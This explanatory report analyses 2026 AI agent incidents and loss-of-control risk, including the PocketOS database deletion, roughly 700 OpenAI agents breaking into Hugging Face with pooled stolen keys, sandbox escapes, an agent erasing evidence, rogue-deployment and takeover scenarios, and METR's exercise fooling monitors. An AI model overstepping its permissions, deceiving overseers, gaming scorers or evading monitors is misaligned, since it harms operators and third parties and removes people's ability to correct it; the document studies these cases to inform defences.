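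The research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, so its results may reflect many more tries as well as skill. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and teamwork. Persistence may also have helped, because an agent that keeps going can get further than an equally skilled one that gives up.

In most business cases, agents have needed little skill to do damage. The PocketOS agent found a key with what the founder, quoted in PC Gamer, called "blanket authority" over what programs could do at the cloud host. With a key that broad, a much weaker model could have sent the same deletion request, and a more capable one would have had no more access.

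Strong security boundaries can also contain a skilled model. In a harder test, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. It also failed to complete a cyber range that simulated industrial control systems. The ranges it did complete had no active defenders and little monitoring.

These objections narrow the premise but don't refute it. Skill matters little when an agent has a master key or faces a very strong boundary, but many real systems fall between those extremes. Even the PocketOS agent had to look for its key in a file unrelated to its task. Three months after Mythos Preview failed to escape the well-configured sandbox, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through flaws in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security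 controls alone won't be enough as agents improve.

If operators respond to cases like PocketOS by limiting what their access keys permit, simple deletions should become rarer. The severe incidents that remain will then more often involve an agent that got past a boundary, so the agents' skill could account for a growing share of the damage even as the total falls.

### Premise 2: more useful agents get more access

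Agents now take on much longer tasks than they did a year ago. At the start of 2026, they could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours or days. By October, agents at OpenAI were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. These figures are based on different standards of success, so they can't be combined into a growth rate.

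Agents also do a larger share of the work at the companies that build them. In August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its live software, according to Benzinga (2026). In September, Claude's share of code contributions was above 90%, according to Infobae (2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

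An agent can't do this much of a company's programming without permission to read and change the company's code. But figures on work don't measure how much access the agents have or how closely people watch them. Anthropic provides more direct evidence, reporting that its own staff came to use Mythos Preview widely because it was so reliable, often with more powerful tools and less human involvement than earlier models had.

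Supervision can also weaken if operators keep the same access rules as models improve. AISI had long given agents open internet access during cyber tests and considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. After its July incident, it acknowledged that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

Giving a safer agent more access can be reasonable and still make the worst case worse. Suppose a company accepts an expected loss of $1,000 a month from its agent. If the agent has a 1% chance each month of destroying everything it can reach, the company can let it reach data worth $100,000. If a new model lowers that chance to 0.1%, the company can let it reach data worth $1 million for the same expected loss. The agent now fails a tenth as often, but each failure does ten times as much damage. These numbers are invented, and real companies would rarely calculate this neatly, but the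 incentive is the same.

Companies don't have to give more capable agents more access. Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls. It released the model only to selected customers and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could do damage that was hard to reverse. In August, Anthropic had no plan to release a more powerful internal model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

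Tighter limits on an agent reduce what it can accomplish as well as what it can damage, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes in describing nested limits on files, network and spending. Limits can also encourage people to watch the agent less. OpenAI's coding tool has a fully automatic mode that operators can tolerate because a sandbox limits the damage. That is reasonable while the sandbox works, but if it fails, there may be nobody watching.

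Premise 2 is therefore a prediction about people and companies. It looks well supported for AI developers, but there is much less evidence about other businesses.

### Premise 3: speed, numbers and pooled discoveries

Much of an agent's speed comes from the systems it uses. Railway's computers took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's data, and would have taken just as long if a person had sent the request. A capable agent saves time between commands by reading each result and choosing its next step without a break. This matters most in long attacks, such as the one on Hugging Face.

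The number of agents matters more when they share what they find. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a working key. If they work alone, on average one of them will have a key. If they share, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a key (1 − 0.99^100), and then all 100 have it. The average number of agents with a key rises from 1 to 63, though no agent has become better at searching. The real agents did something similar when one found 14 Hugging Face keys and posted them on the message board.

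Sharing also allowed experiments that a lone agent would have no reason to run. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents volunteered to take down the program they were supposed to attack, so that others could learn what happened next. Long-running agents looked for recruits that had little of their budget left. The group reached several milestones that the investigators think even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

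However, large groups are inefficient and easy to notice. Agents duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped. The group looked for a general method of fooling the scorer but did not find one in the period they studied. An earlier group had revealed itself by crashing Artifactory.

The agents failed to reach their goal but still damaged Hugging Face. They did most of the damage while looking for information that might have helped them.

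It is less clear that better models caused the larger number of agents. OpenAI decided how many agents to launch and gave them a shared service. With a message board, 1,200 copies of an older model might also pool their discoveries, while a newer model in a single sandbox could not. The number of agents is mostly growth through access, while their ability to divide up work and build on each other's results is growth through capability.

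### Premise 4: harder to notice, harder to undo

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that people become less able in practice to monitor, understand and correct agents as the agents become more capable and get more tools. The paper asserts this general pattern without measuring it. One reason to expect it, according to Anthropic, is that more capable models often use complex tools in ways that an average user finds less intuitive.

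Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The testers missed its most worrying behaviour, which emerged only during later internal use. They had struggled to imitate very long sessions, and many of the worst actions were too rare to appear in a small sample.

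The volume of code also makes it harder to check. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the same Infobae report. An engineer can't read 45 times as much code with the same care, so people must skim it or rely on other AI systems to check it.

Those checks can work well. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewing model on some of the records from the Hugging Face attack and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Deliberate concealment also seems rare in ordinary work. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million records of coding sessions, and none by the final version. These figures exclude any cover-ups the monitoring missed.

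Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before an agent exploits them. Mythos Preview found "thousands" of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software in about a month, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But 99% of them had still not been fixed, and Anthropic had not reported how many it had confirmed. AI had made finding flaws much faster, but someone still had to write, test and install each repair. Until then, a similarly skilled agent could find and use the same flaws. OpenAI warns that a group of agents may need only one misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment.

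Faster repairs could change this balance, so either side could gain the long-term advantage. The immediate risk is greatest for organisations that install repairs slowly and have no AI tools monitoring their systems.

Whether the owners can undo the damage depends less on the model. According to a Railway post quoted by Tom's Hardware, until PocketOS lost its data, customers who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. The agent sent its request as a program, so this protection against human mistakes didn't apply. Railway later made such deletions easier to undo, without any improvement in the agent.

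More skill may change the kind of harm agents do, however. A backup can restore what an agent carelessly deletes, but it can't undo an intrusion in which an agent copies private data. If capable agents cause fewer careless deletions and more intrusions, a smaller share of the damage will be recoverable. There are too few documented cases to tell whether this is happening.

### Premise 5: does overstepping become rare enough?

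The first four premises concern the damage from each incident. The total also depends on how many tasks agents do and how often a task ends in an incident:

total damage = tasks × chance of an incident per task × average damage per incident

Every number in this table is invented.

| Situation | Tasks | Incidents | Average damage | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 100 | $10,000 | $1 million |
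| Half as many incidents, each five times as damaging | 1 million | 50 | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| A tenth as many incidents, each five times as damaging | 1 million | 10 | $50,000 | $0.5 million |
| Half the chance per task, five times the damage, ten times the use | 10 million | 500 | $50,000 | $25 million |

Over the same number of tasks, a newer model does less total damage than an older one only if the number of incidents falls by a larger factor than the damage per incident rises. If the older model caused 100 incidents and each of the newer model's incidents does five times the damage, the newer model must cause fewer than 20 for the total to fall.

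The average can hide how unevenly the damage falls. In the second row, 49 of the 50 incidents might cost $10,000 each while one costs $2.01 million. Nearly every customer would see the same kind of incident half as often and correctly conclude that the new model was safer for them, but the total would have risen from $1 million to $2.5 million because of that one incident.

Better models probably make fewer blunders, which is a serious objection to premise 5. If most of today's damage comes from agents that misread a situation while they have powerful access, better judgement could reduce the damage even if their access stays the same. Some published tests support this. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, destructive behaviour was about half as common in Mythos Preview as in Claude Opus 4.6. But across the industry, newer models have overstepped less in some product families and more in others,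 so nobody can count on a steady fall.

If incidents halved but the average damage more than doubled, total damage would still rise, and nobody has measured that average. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's reckless actions were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. It bases this partly on a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one incident, a researcher asked the agent to end one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. This supports the claim about consequences, but the damage also depended on wide permissions, since an agent that could stop only that researcher's jobs could not have shut down other people's.

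A rise in incidents may also reflect only greater use. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues published their report in February. In the last row of the table, total damage is 25 times as high as with the older model, but use is 10 times as high, so damage per task is only 2.5 times as high. A company deciding whether to give an agent a task should care about the damage per task, while a government or an insurer also has to care about the total.

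The worst documented cases, including the three that Anthropic disclosed in July, happened in tests with cyber safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Ordinary customers don't use agents this way, so these cases don't show how severe incidents in public products would be.

The objection is weaker for AI developers themselves. They will keep testing their strongest models without filters, often before public release, because they need to know what the models can do. Some of Mythos Preview's internal incidents also happened while staff were using it for real work. These incidents were far less serious than the Hugging Face attack, which is some evidence that ordinary use is safer, but they show that agents can also overstep outside cyberattack tests.

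In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty. The ratings show that a well-informed company became less confident, but not that average damage had risen by any particular amount.

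### Three incidents compared

The table compares an incident in public deployment with two in evaluations.

| | PocketOS, April 2026 | AISI, July 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Public deployment | Evaluation, cyber filters off | Evaluation, cyber filters off |
| Reach | One company's live database and the backups stored with it | Open-source developers and other people online; 19 unsanctioned actions | 41 live servers, four private code repositories, some private datasets |
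| Speed | Nine seconds | Up to three days of activity | Under 13 hours from one server to administrator-level access |
| Number of agents | 1 | 10, with most actions by one agent | About 700 |
| Time to stop | Nobody could step in before the deletion finished | Up to three days before the alert, then under an hour | About two days after agents first ran commands on a server |
| Recoverability | Data back in about three days; a day of disrupted rentals was not reversible | No resulting harm found; GitHub helped remove what the agents left | Stolen keys could be replaced; copied data could not be recalled |

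The Hugging Face attack had the widest technical reach and the most agents, and it involved a more capable model than the PocketOS deletion. But damage didn't rise steadily with capability across the incidents in the table. The oldest model did the fastest damage, deleting PocketOS's database with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. In the AISI case, a newer model with open internet access caused no known harm, partly because people recognised its malicious code.

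Three cases could not prove a trend even if every row showed the same pattern. Three incidents of different sizes, placed in random order, would run from smallest to largest one time in six. These three also aren't a random sample, since people document an incident more thoroughly when it is severe or surprising.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one. The model, the task, the number of agents, the safeguards and the systems within reach all changed between PocketOS and Hugging Face, and any of these differences might have affected the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, and this comparison has the same limits.

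### How to measure capability and access separately

Researchers could separate the effects of capability and access by changing one at a time. They would build a sealed copy of a company, with invented customers, backups, code and business partners, and assign a monetary value to everything in it before the test. They would then give an older and a newer model the same tasks, testing each with both narrow and broad access. All the agents would have the same budget and a working way to stop. Some tasks would be impossible to complete within the rules, because agents are most likely to break the rules on such tasks.

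The results might look like this, with invented figures for the average damage per run:

| | Narrow key | Wide key |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $1 | $40 |
| Newer model | $6 | $20 |

Comparing the two models with the same key shows the effect of capability. With the narrow key, the newer model does six times as much damage as the older one because it finds ways past the boundary, as premise 1 predicts. With the wide key, it does half as much damage as the older one because it makes fewer mistakes. Comparing the two keys for the same model shows the effect of access.

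Both sides could therefore be right about different operators. The newer model would be safer for a company with loose permissions, and the older one for a company with tight permissions. A test that used only one kind of key would show only half of this pattern, and researchers might report it as the whole.

The table also shows that there may be no single answer to how much of the increase comes from capability. Suppose a company replaces the older model and widens the key at the same time, and average damage rises from $1 to $20. If it had changed the model first, capability would have added $5 and access another $14. If it had widened the key first, access would have added $39 and capability would have reduced the damage by $20. Researchers should report all four results, not only the total increase.

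Ying and colleagues' experiment on missing limits already has part of this design, because it varied whether a forbidden action was available. To test the scaling argument, researchers would also need to compare successive models and measure the size of the damage, since the experiment's main result covers only whether a loss of control occurred. They could test premise 3 by adding runs with one agent or a hundred, and with or without a shared message board. For premise 4, they could give the same monitor the records from each model and measure how long it took to raise an alarm.

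If an incident happens once in 10,000 runs, the test would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and many more to estimate the average damage. Restarting agents from shortly before a known incident would produce more failures from the same number of runs, but would not show how often agents get into that position. Outside researchers would also need access to the models. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, and suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

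A sealed test may still mislead if the models recognise that it is a test. In about 29% of the records from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, researchers found signs that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested.

No sealed test can verify premise 2, because the researchers choose the permissions. A company could study it during a normal upgrade by giving the new model to a random half of its teams while keeping everyone's permissions, supervision and number of agents the same. Differences in damage between the two halves would show the effect of capability. After a few months, the company would let teams adjust access within safe limits and record what they changed. If teams with the new model gave their agents broader permissions and checked on them less often than the other teams, that would be direct evidence for premise 2. Severe incidents would probably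 be too rare to count in one company, but it could still record blocked attempts and the value of the data each agent could reach.

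## Could such incidents grow into a lasting loss of control?

Every known incident has ended. Some agents finished, stopped or ran out of budget, and people shut down the others. In a lasting loss of control, agents would go on acting against their operators' wishes and people would have no realistic way to stop them. This is close to the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

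For a loss of control to last, agents would have to survive attempts to shut them down, get computing power and the money to pay for it, and stay hidden until they had secured both. They would also need a goal that gave them a reason to do all this after their task was over. Severe damage alone would not be enough. An agent that erased every record at a large bank in a minute and then did nothing else would cause a disaster, but it would be easy to stop.

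### What the agents would need

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on machines it controlled. To survive a shutdown, agents would need either a copy of the model's weights on hardware outside the developer's control or a run inside the company that the staff don't know about. There is no public evidence that the agents in that attack had either. The American entrepreneur Andrew Yang has said that sources at an AI company told him the agents left self-replicating code on web forums, but nobody has confirmed this, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

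A shutdown can also fail without any resistance from the agent. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model caused the failure, but an agent trying to copy itself elsewhere would have had those two and a half hours to do it.

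Computing power is harder to get than a password. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that a group of AI agents needs a model and the computing power to run it, which he calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that criminals control, and it costs little to keep going because its software runs on its victims' devices. The owner of a commercial model can watch the agents that use it and cut them off, and even if agents use a freely downloadable model, someone has to pay for the computing.

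Agents might steal the computing power instead. *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions* mentions an earlier report of an agent called ROME, which secretly took over graphics processors during its training to mine cryptocurrency. This second-hand account shows that an agent can take resources that could be worth money, but not that it can keep them, since the owner can take the processors back after noticing the loss.

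Agents have already escaped notice for days or weeks, mostly because nobody was looking in the right place. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says people had made only about 20 edits there in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public. The posts were not well hidden, and outsiders could rebuild the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Some agents have hidden their actions more deliberately. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that had to use a particular program for a task but did the task without it and added code that erased the evidence.

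There is least evidence that agents have goals that outlast their tasks. Agents have broken out of sandboxes, stolen keys and deceived people, but almost always to finish an assignment or get a better score. An agent seeking a score has a reason to avoid shutdown only until it gets that score.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, examined how far agents inside AI companies could get if they attempted a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

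These limits match the agents' strengths and weaknesses. When results were easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a hidden deployment would need most.

METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. On this evidence, an agent might start a rogue deployment to get more computing time for a difficult problem, but would have little reason to defend the deployment after solving the problem.

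METR also tested the monitoring by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Those monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that with that access they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models can't work through long problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of finding a plan to misbehave. This depends on models continuing to reason at length and in plain language, and GPT-6 Astra already writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

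The findings describe agents from February and March 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months unless companies improved alignment, security and monitoring. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves on a message board, which gives some support to that prediction. But OpenAI had launched these agents itself and could still end their runs, so they were not a rogue deployment that could survive a determined shutdown.

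METR's reassurance also depends on a company investigating. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June and let the run continue. In July, the company learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended. Even if agents could not withstand a determined search, they could still do a lot before anyone started one.

### How serious a warning was the Hugging Face attack?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, considers the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. Writing for herself rather than METR, she compared it with the typical reward hacks on public record six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. By that comparison, she wrote in August, the attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The figure is her impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not the probability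 of a takeover.

Cotra sees movement in four respects: how many agents were involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals were, and how much they deceived. The last two matter most for a lasting loss of control. Some projects on the message board continued after the agents that started them were gone, and some agents gave up their own chances to benefit the group. Cotra also points out that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. They made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had focused on it.

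Cotra expects a takeover to go through an AI company first. After another jump of the same size, agents might try hard to maintain a hidden deployment inside the company. She thinks the leading agents will probably be capable of starting one by about the end of February 2027. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the group could gain control over how the company builds the next ones. If governments and armed forces also depended on them by then, the agents might be able to seize physical power. Cotra's six-month estimate applies only to the first step.

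Her argument is strongest where it relies on what the agents did. Calling the attack halfway to a takeover is harder to support, because nobody has seen a takeover to compare it with. The description also assumes a second jump as large as the first, and two data points can't establish that pace. So far, later incidents have not shown another such jump. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used developer keys to collect government data and had reposted public information from the US financial regulator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said then that the Hugging Face attack was "still the most severe event we've seen", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). But only two months had passed since the attack, and OpenAI had tightened its security in between.

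Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries mainly about capability. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, according to *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* in Tom's Guide. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be at least 70 times the $1.4 billion at which Bounded loss of control begins on Stix and colleagues' scale. The loss of control would not necessarily be permanent, because people might still regain control at great cost.

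The security specialists Sabin interviewed disagreed. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel said that persistent groups of agents could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that people who make such forecasts don't explain how it would happen. These views conflict less than they seem to, because compromising a few software providers would be enough to cause enormous damage, whereas keeping control of the internet would require holding all those different networks while their owners repair them.

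Other critics of Amodei's call for slower development object to the politics. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, suspects AI companies of asking for regulation to avoid liability for the damage they cause. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has refused to relieve them of that liability. Hindustan Times describes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as the most vocal critic, and points out that his company sells hardware that AI developers would buy less of if development slowed. Financial motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show what agents can do.

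Many people blame the attack mainly on OpenAI's poor security and impossible tasks. They argue that the agents were only trying to score well, and that nothing on the public record shows they tried to keep power afterwards. This explanation fits almost everything the agents did in July, but it is less reassuring about future incidents, because a model may still tend to go past known limits after the developer has changed the tasks and fixed the security.

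The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI combines both views. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the default interpretation of the attack, and its immediate lesson, is that security was neglected. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, argues that people can lose control when a system has a misaligned goal, is skilled enough to act on it and operates in an environment that doesn't stop it. He thinks the attack met all three conditions.

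Those conditions fit the panel's broad definition of loss of control, but the loss would last only if people could never stop the agents. The panel calls the attack a warning of "one possible route" and gives no probability or date for a severe outcome. It also does not take this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is the most defensible position on the current evidence, but it does little to help governments decide how much to spend on preventing the worst case.

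### When people can't afford to switch a system off

*The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a different route, which doesn't require agents to resist shutdown. Stix and colleagues expect AI to keep improving and organisations, under economic and strategic pressure, to use it in more critical work with more tools and wider permissions. Unless people manage this carefully, they think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

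Solving alignment would not remove the risk of a lasting loss of control, because a malfunction alone could also cause one. Careful limits might not hold either. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more tools and permissions.

Suppose a country's electricity companies let AI agents balance supply and demand, and over ten years they stop training people to do the job. Then an update makes the agents misjudge demand, and power fails in one city after another. The operators can switch the agents off in a second, but nobody is left who can run the grid without them. They either leave the faulty agents in charge or accept a blackout that lasts until they have trained new staff. Ten years earlier, the operators would have fixed the same small fault in an afternoon by going back to manual control.

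In this route, people come to depend on AI agents through thousands of separate decisions that may each be sensible. It requires no hidden copies, stolen computing power or lasting goals. It overlaps with Cotra's route, whose later steps also assume that companies and governments rely on the agents. AI companies are already well on the way to this dependence, with Claude writing most of Anthropic's code. But a company that can still read its code and hire programmers could reverse it, slowly and at great expense. There is much less evidence about dependence in electricity, finance or defence.

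Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that society would never face a threat of this kind, but they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. Their claim depends heavily on having no time limit. To use hypothetical numbers, a constant 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would mean about a 39% chance of at least one over 50 years, and near certainty over centuries. If people halved the yearly chance every decade, the total would stay below about 18% over any length of time. The Playbook recommends keeping vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, testing, limits on use and emergency plans. This would work over the long run only if those measures improved faster than dependence grew.

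### When near misses predict disasters

Amodei observed that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Other industries have made the mistake of dismissing such incidents. In late 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same error on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses.

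In a similar case from nuclear power, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at about 9% power, so it suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, nearly the same sequence happened at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was close to full power, and part of its core melted.

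Each near miss predicted the later disaster because it had the same cause. It was less serious only because of the circumstances, which were a little more height above a mountain in one case and a reactor that happened to be running at low power in the other. With enough repetitions, worse circumstances were bound to occur.

Small incidents predict a large one much less well when its cause is different. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken declining personal injury rates as a sign that its plants were safe. Those rates mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts. The explosion came from an overfilled processing tower, and a refinery can have few falls while its instruments and alarms are in poor condition.

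The Hugging Face attack is a near miss of the first kind for another large break-in, because the same causes could do far more harm if a hospital or a bank were within reach. The agents deliberately went past their limits, pooled stolen keys and kept going while the staff responded slowly. The attack is weaker evidence for a lasting loss of control, which would require at least one condition that was absent here. The agents had no independent computing power, faced no serious attempt to shut them down, and showed no goal beyond the evaluation.

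The likelihood of a lasting loss of control depends on whether the four missing conditions are connected. These are surviving a shutdown, getting resources, staying hidden and having a lasting goal. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all four is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If a single cause produces all four, the chance is 10%. A more capable model could meet the first three at once, because the same skills help with each. It is less clear that capability also produces a lasting goal. Longer tasks might do so, since an agent that works for months needs to protect its access and computing power from interruptions, and training could reward it for this.

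An incident is strong evidence for a dangerous explanation only if it would be much less likely under a harmless one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company's agents have a goal of keeping power, and a 90% chance that they only try to get high scores. The table shows how three observations would change the 10% estimate. All the numbers are invented.

| Observation | Chance if the agents aim to keep power | Chance if they only chase scores | Belief afterwards |
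|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company during a test | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Agents keep secret copies running after the test is over | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Agents stop as soon as they have a passing score | 10% | 60% | 2% |

A break-in raises the belief that an agent aims to keep power only from 10% to 18%, because agents that chase scores also have a reason to break in. Secret copies that kept running after the test would raise it to 53%, since an agent that only wanted the score would have no use for them. The copies could therefore be a far more important warning than the break-in, even if they did no damage. Agents that aim to keep power might also stop on cue to avoid suspicion. If they did so often, seeing an agent stop would be less reassuring than the table suggests.

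The record of successful stops is also limited evidence. Even if all 22 incidents in Bouke's review count as successes, people could still fail to stop up to about 13% of similar incidents, at the usual 95% confidence level. A longer record would lower that figure, but it would mostly cover agents that made little effort to avoid being stopped, so even a thousand stops would be little evidence about agents that planned for a shutdown. The record also leaves out any agents that nobody has found.

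AI companies mostly choose which incidents to disclose, whereas airlines learn from near misses because crews report them even when nothing has gone wrong. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't know for sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

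More reports would help only if they recorded what distinguishes a break-in from the start of a lasting loss of control. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether different copies of a model colluded and whether the agents tried to deceive people. To make that distinction, they would also need to check whether any agent copied its model, kept computing power after its task had ended or interfered with a shutdown. An attempt at any of these would deserve a full investigation even if it failed within seconds.

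## What keeps the damage small?

Operators can give agents fewer reasons to overstep, make attempts less likely to succeed, limit what a successful attempt can destroy, and end the incident sooner. Some of these measures are instructions, which work only if the model follows them, and others are limits that the surrounding system enforces whatever the model does. Instructions can prevent a lot of damage even though, as Techzine argued after the PocketOS deletion, security rules in prompts "do not function as enforceable control mechanisms". In Bouke's model, halving the rate of forbidden attempts lowers the chance of an escape as much as halving the share of attempts that succeed.

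### Fewer attempts

An agent that can finish its task within the rules has less reason to break them, so operators should check that this is possible before they start a run. AISI is adding such checks because it misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe wrongly that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Checking is harder in training, where OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but can't easily guarantee that every task is solvable, because its runs are so large and are subject to small configuration errors and unreliable infrastructure.

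Removing every unsolved task from an evaluation would also make it less useful. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model has solved may include the ones that would show whether the next model is better. Evaluators can keep such tasks if they give agents an accepted way to give up.

Operators can also keep an agent's limits in its record during a long task. When the scaffold replaces old text with a summary, it can copy the limits word for word instead of relying on a model to include them. This adds a few lines of text. In simulated tasks run by Ying and colleagues, restoring lost limits cut the rate of loss of control from 62% to 0%. Keeping the limits in the record would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, in which agents wrote that they were outside their limits and continued.

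Giving an agent an accepted way to stop can help even when the task is impossible. With one, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. But agents often fail to recognise that they should stop. Bouke cites FeasiGen, a test that removes a tool the task requires. The nine models tested wrongly continued on between 23.5% and 73.9% of the impossible tasks. In HopRefusalBench, another test he cites, further searching led agents to reverse between 20.4% and 67.3% of their initially correct refusals. An agent's request to stop should therefore end the run at once, so that the agent can't reverse its decision.

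Operators also need to test that the agent's stop command works. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times with a command that didn't work, and later broke into a stranger's machine. The main drawback of letting agents quit easily is that some will give up on tasks that are hard but solvable. That loses work, and in an evaluation it makes the model look less capable than it is.

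Instructions may also explain part of the hundredfold fall in attacks that OpenAI measured with its public prompt and software. But OpenAI changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

### Attempts that fail

Narrow permissions are the most direct enforced limit on damage. Hugging Face's systems denied a GPT-5.6 Sol agent's request for more information than its stolen key allowed. PocketOS lacked this protection because a key its staff created to manage web addresses could also delete storage.

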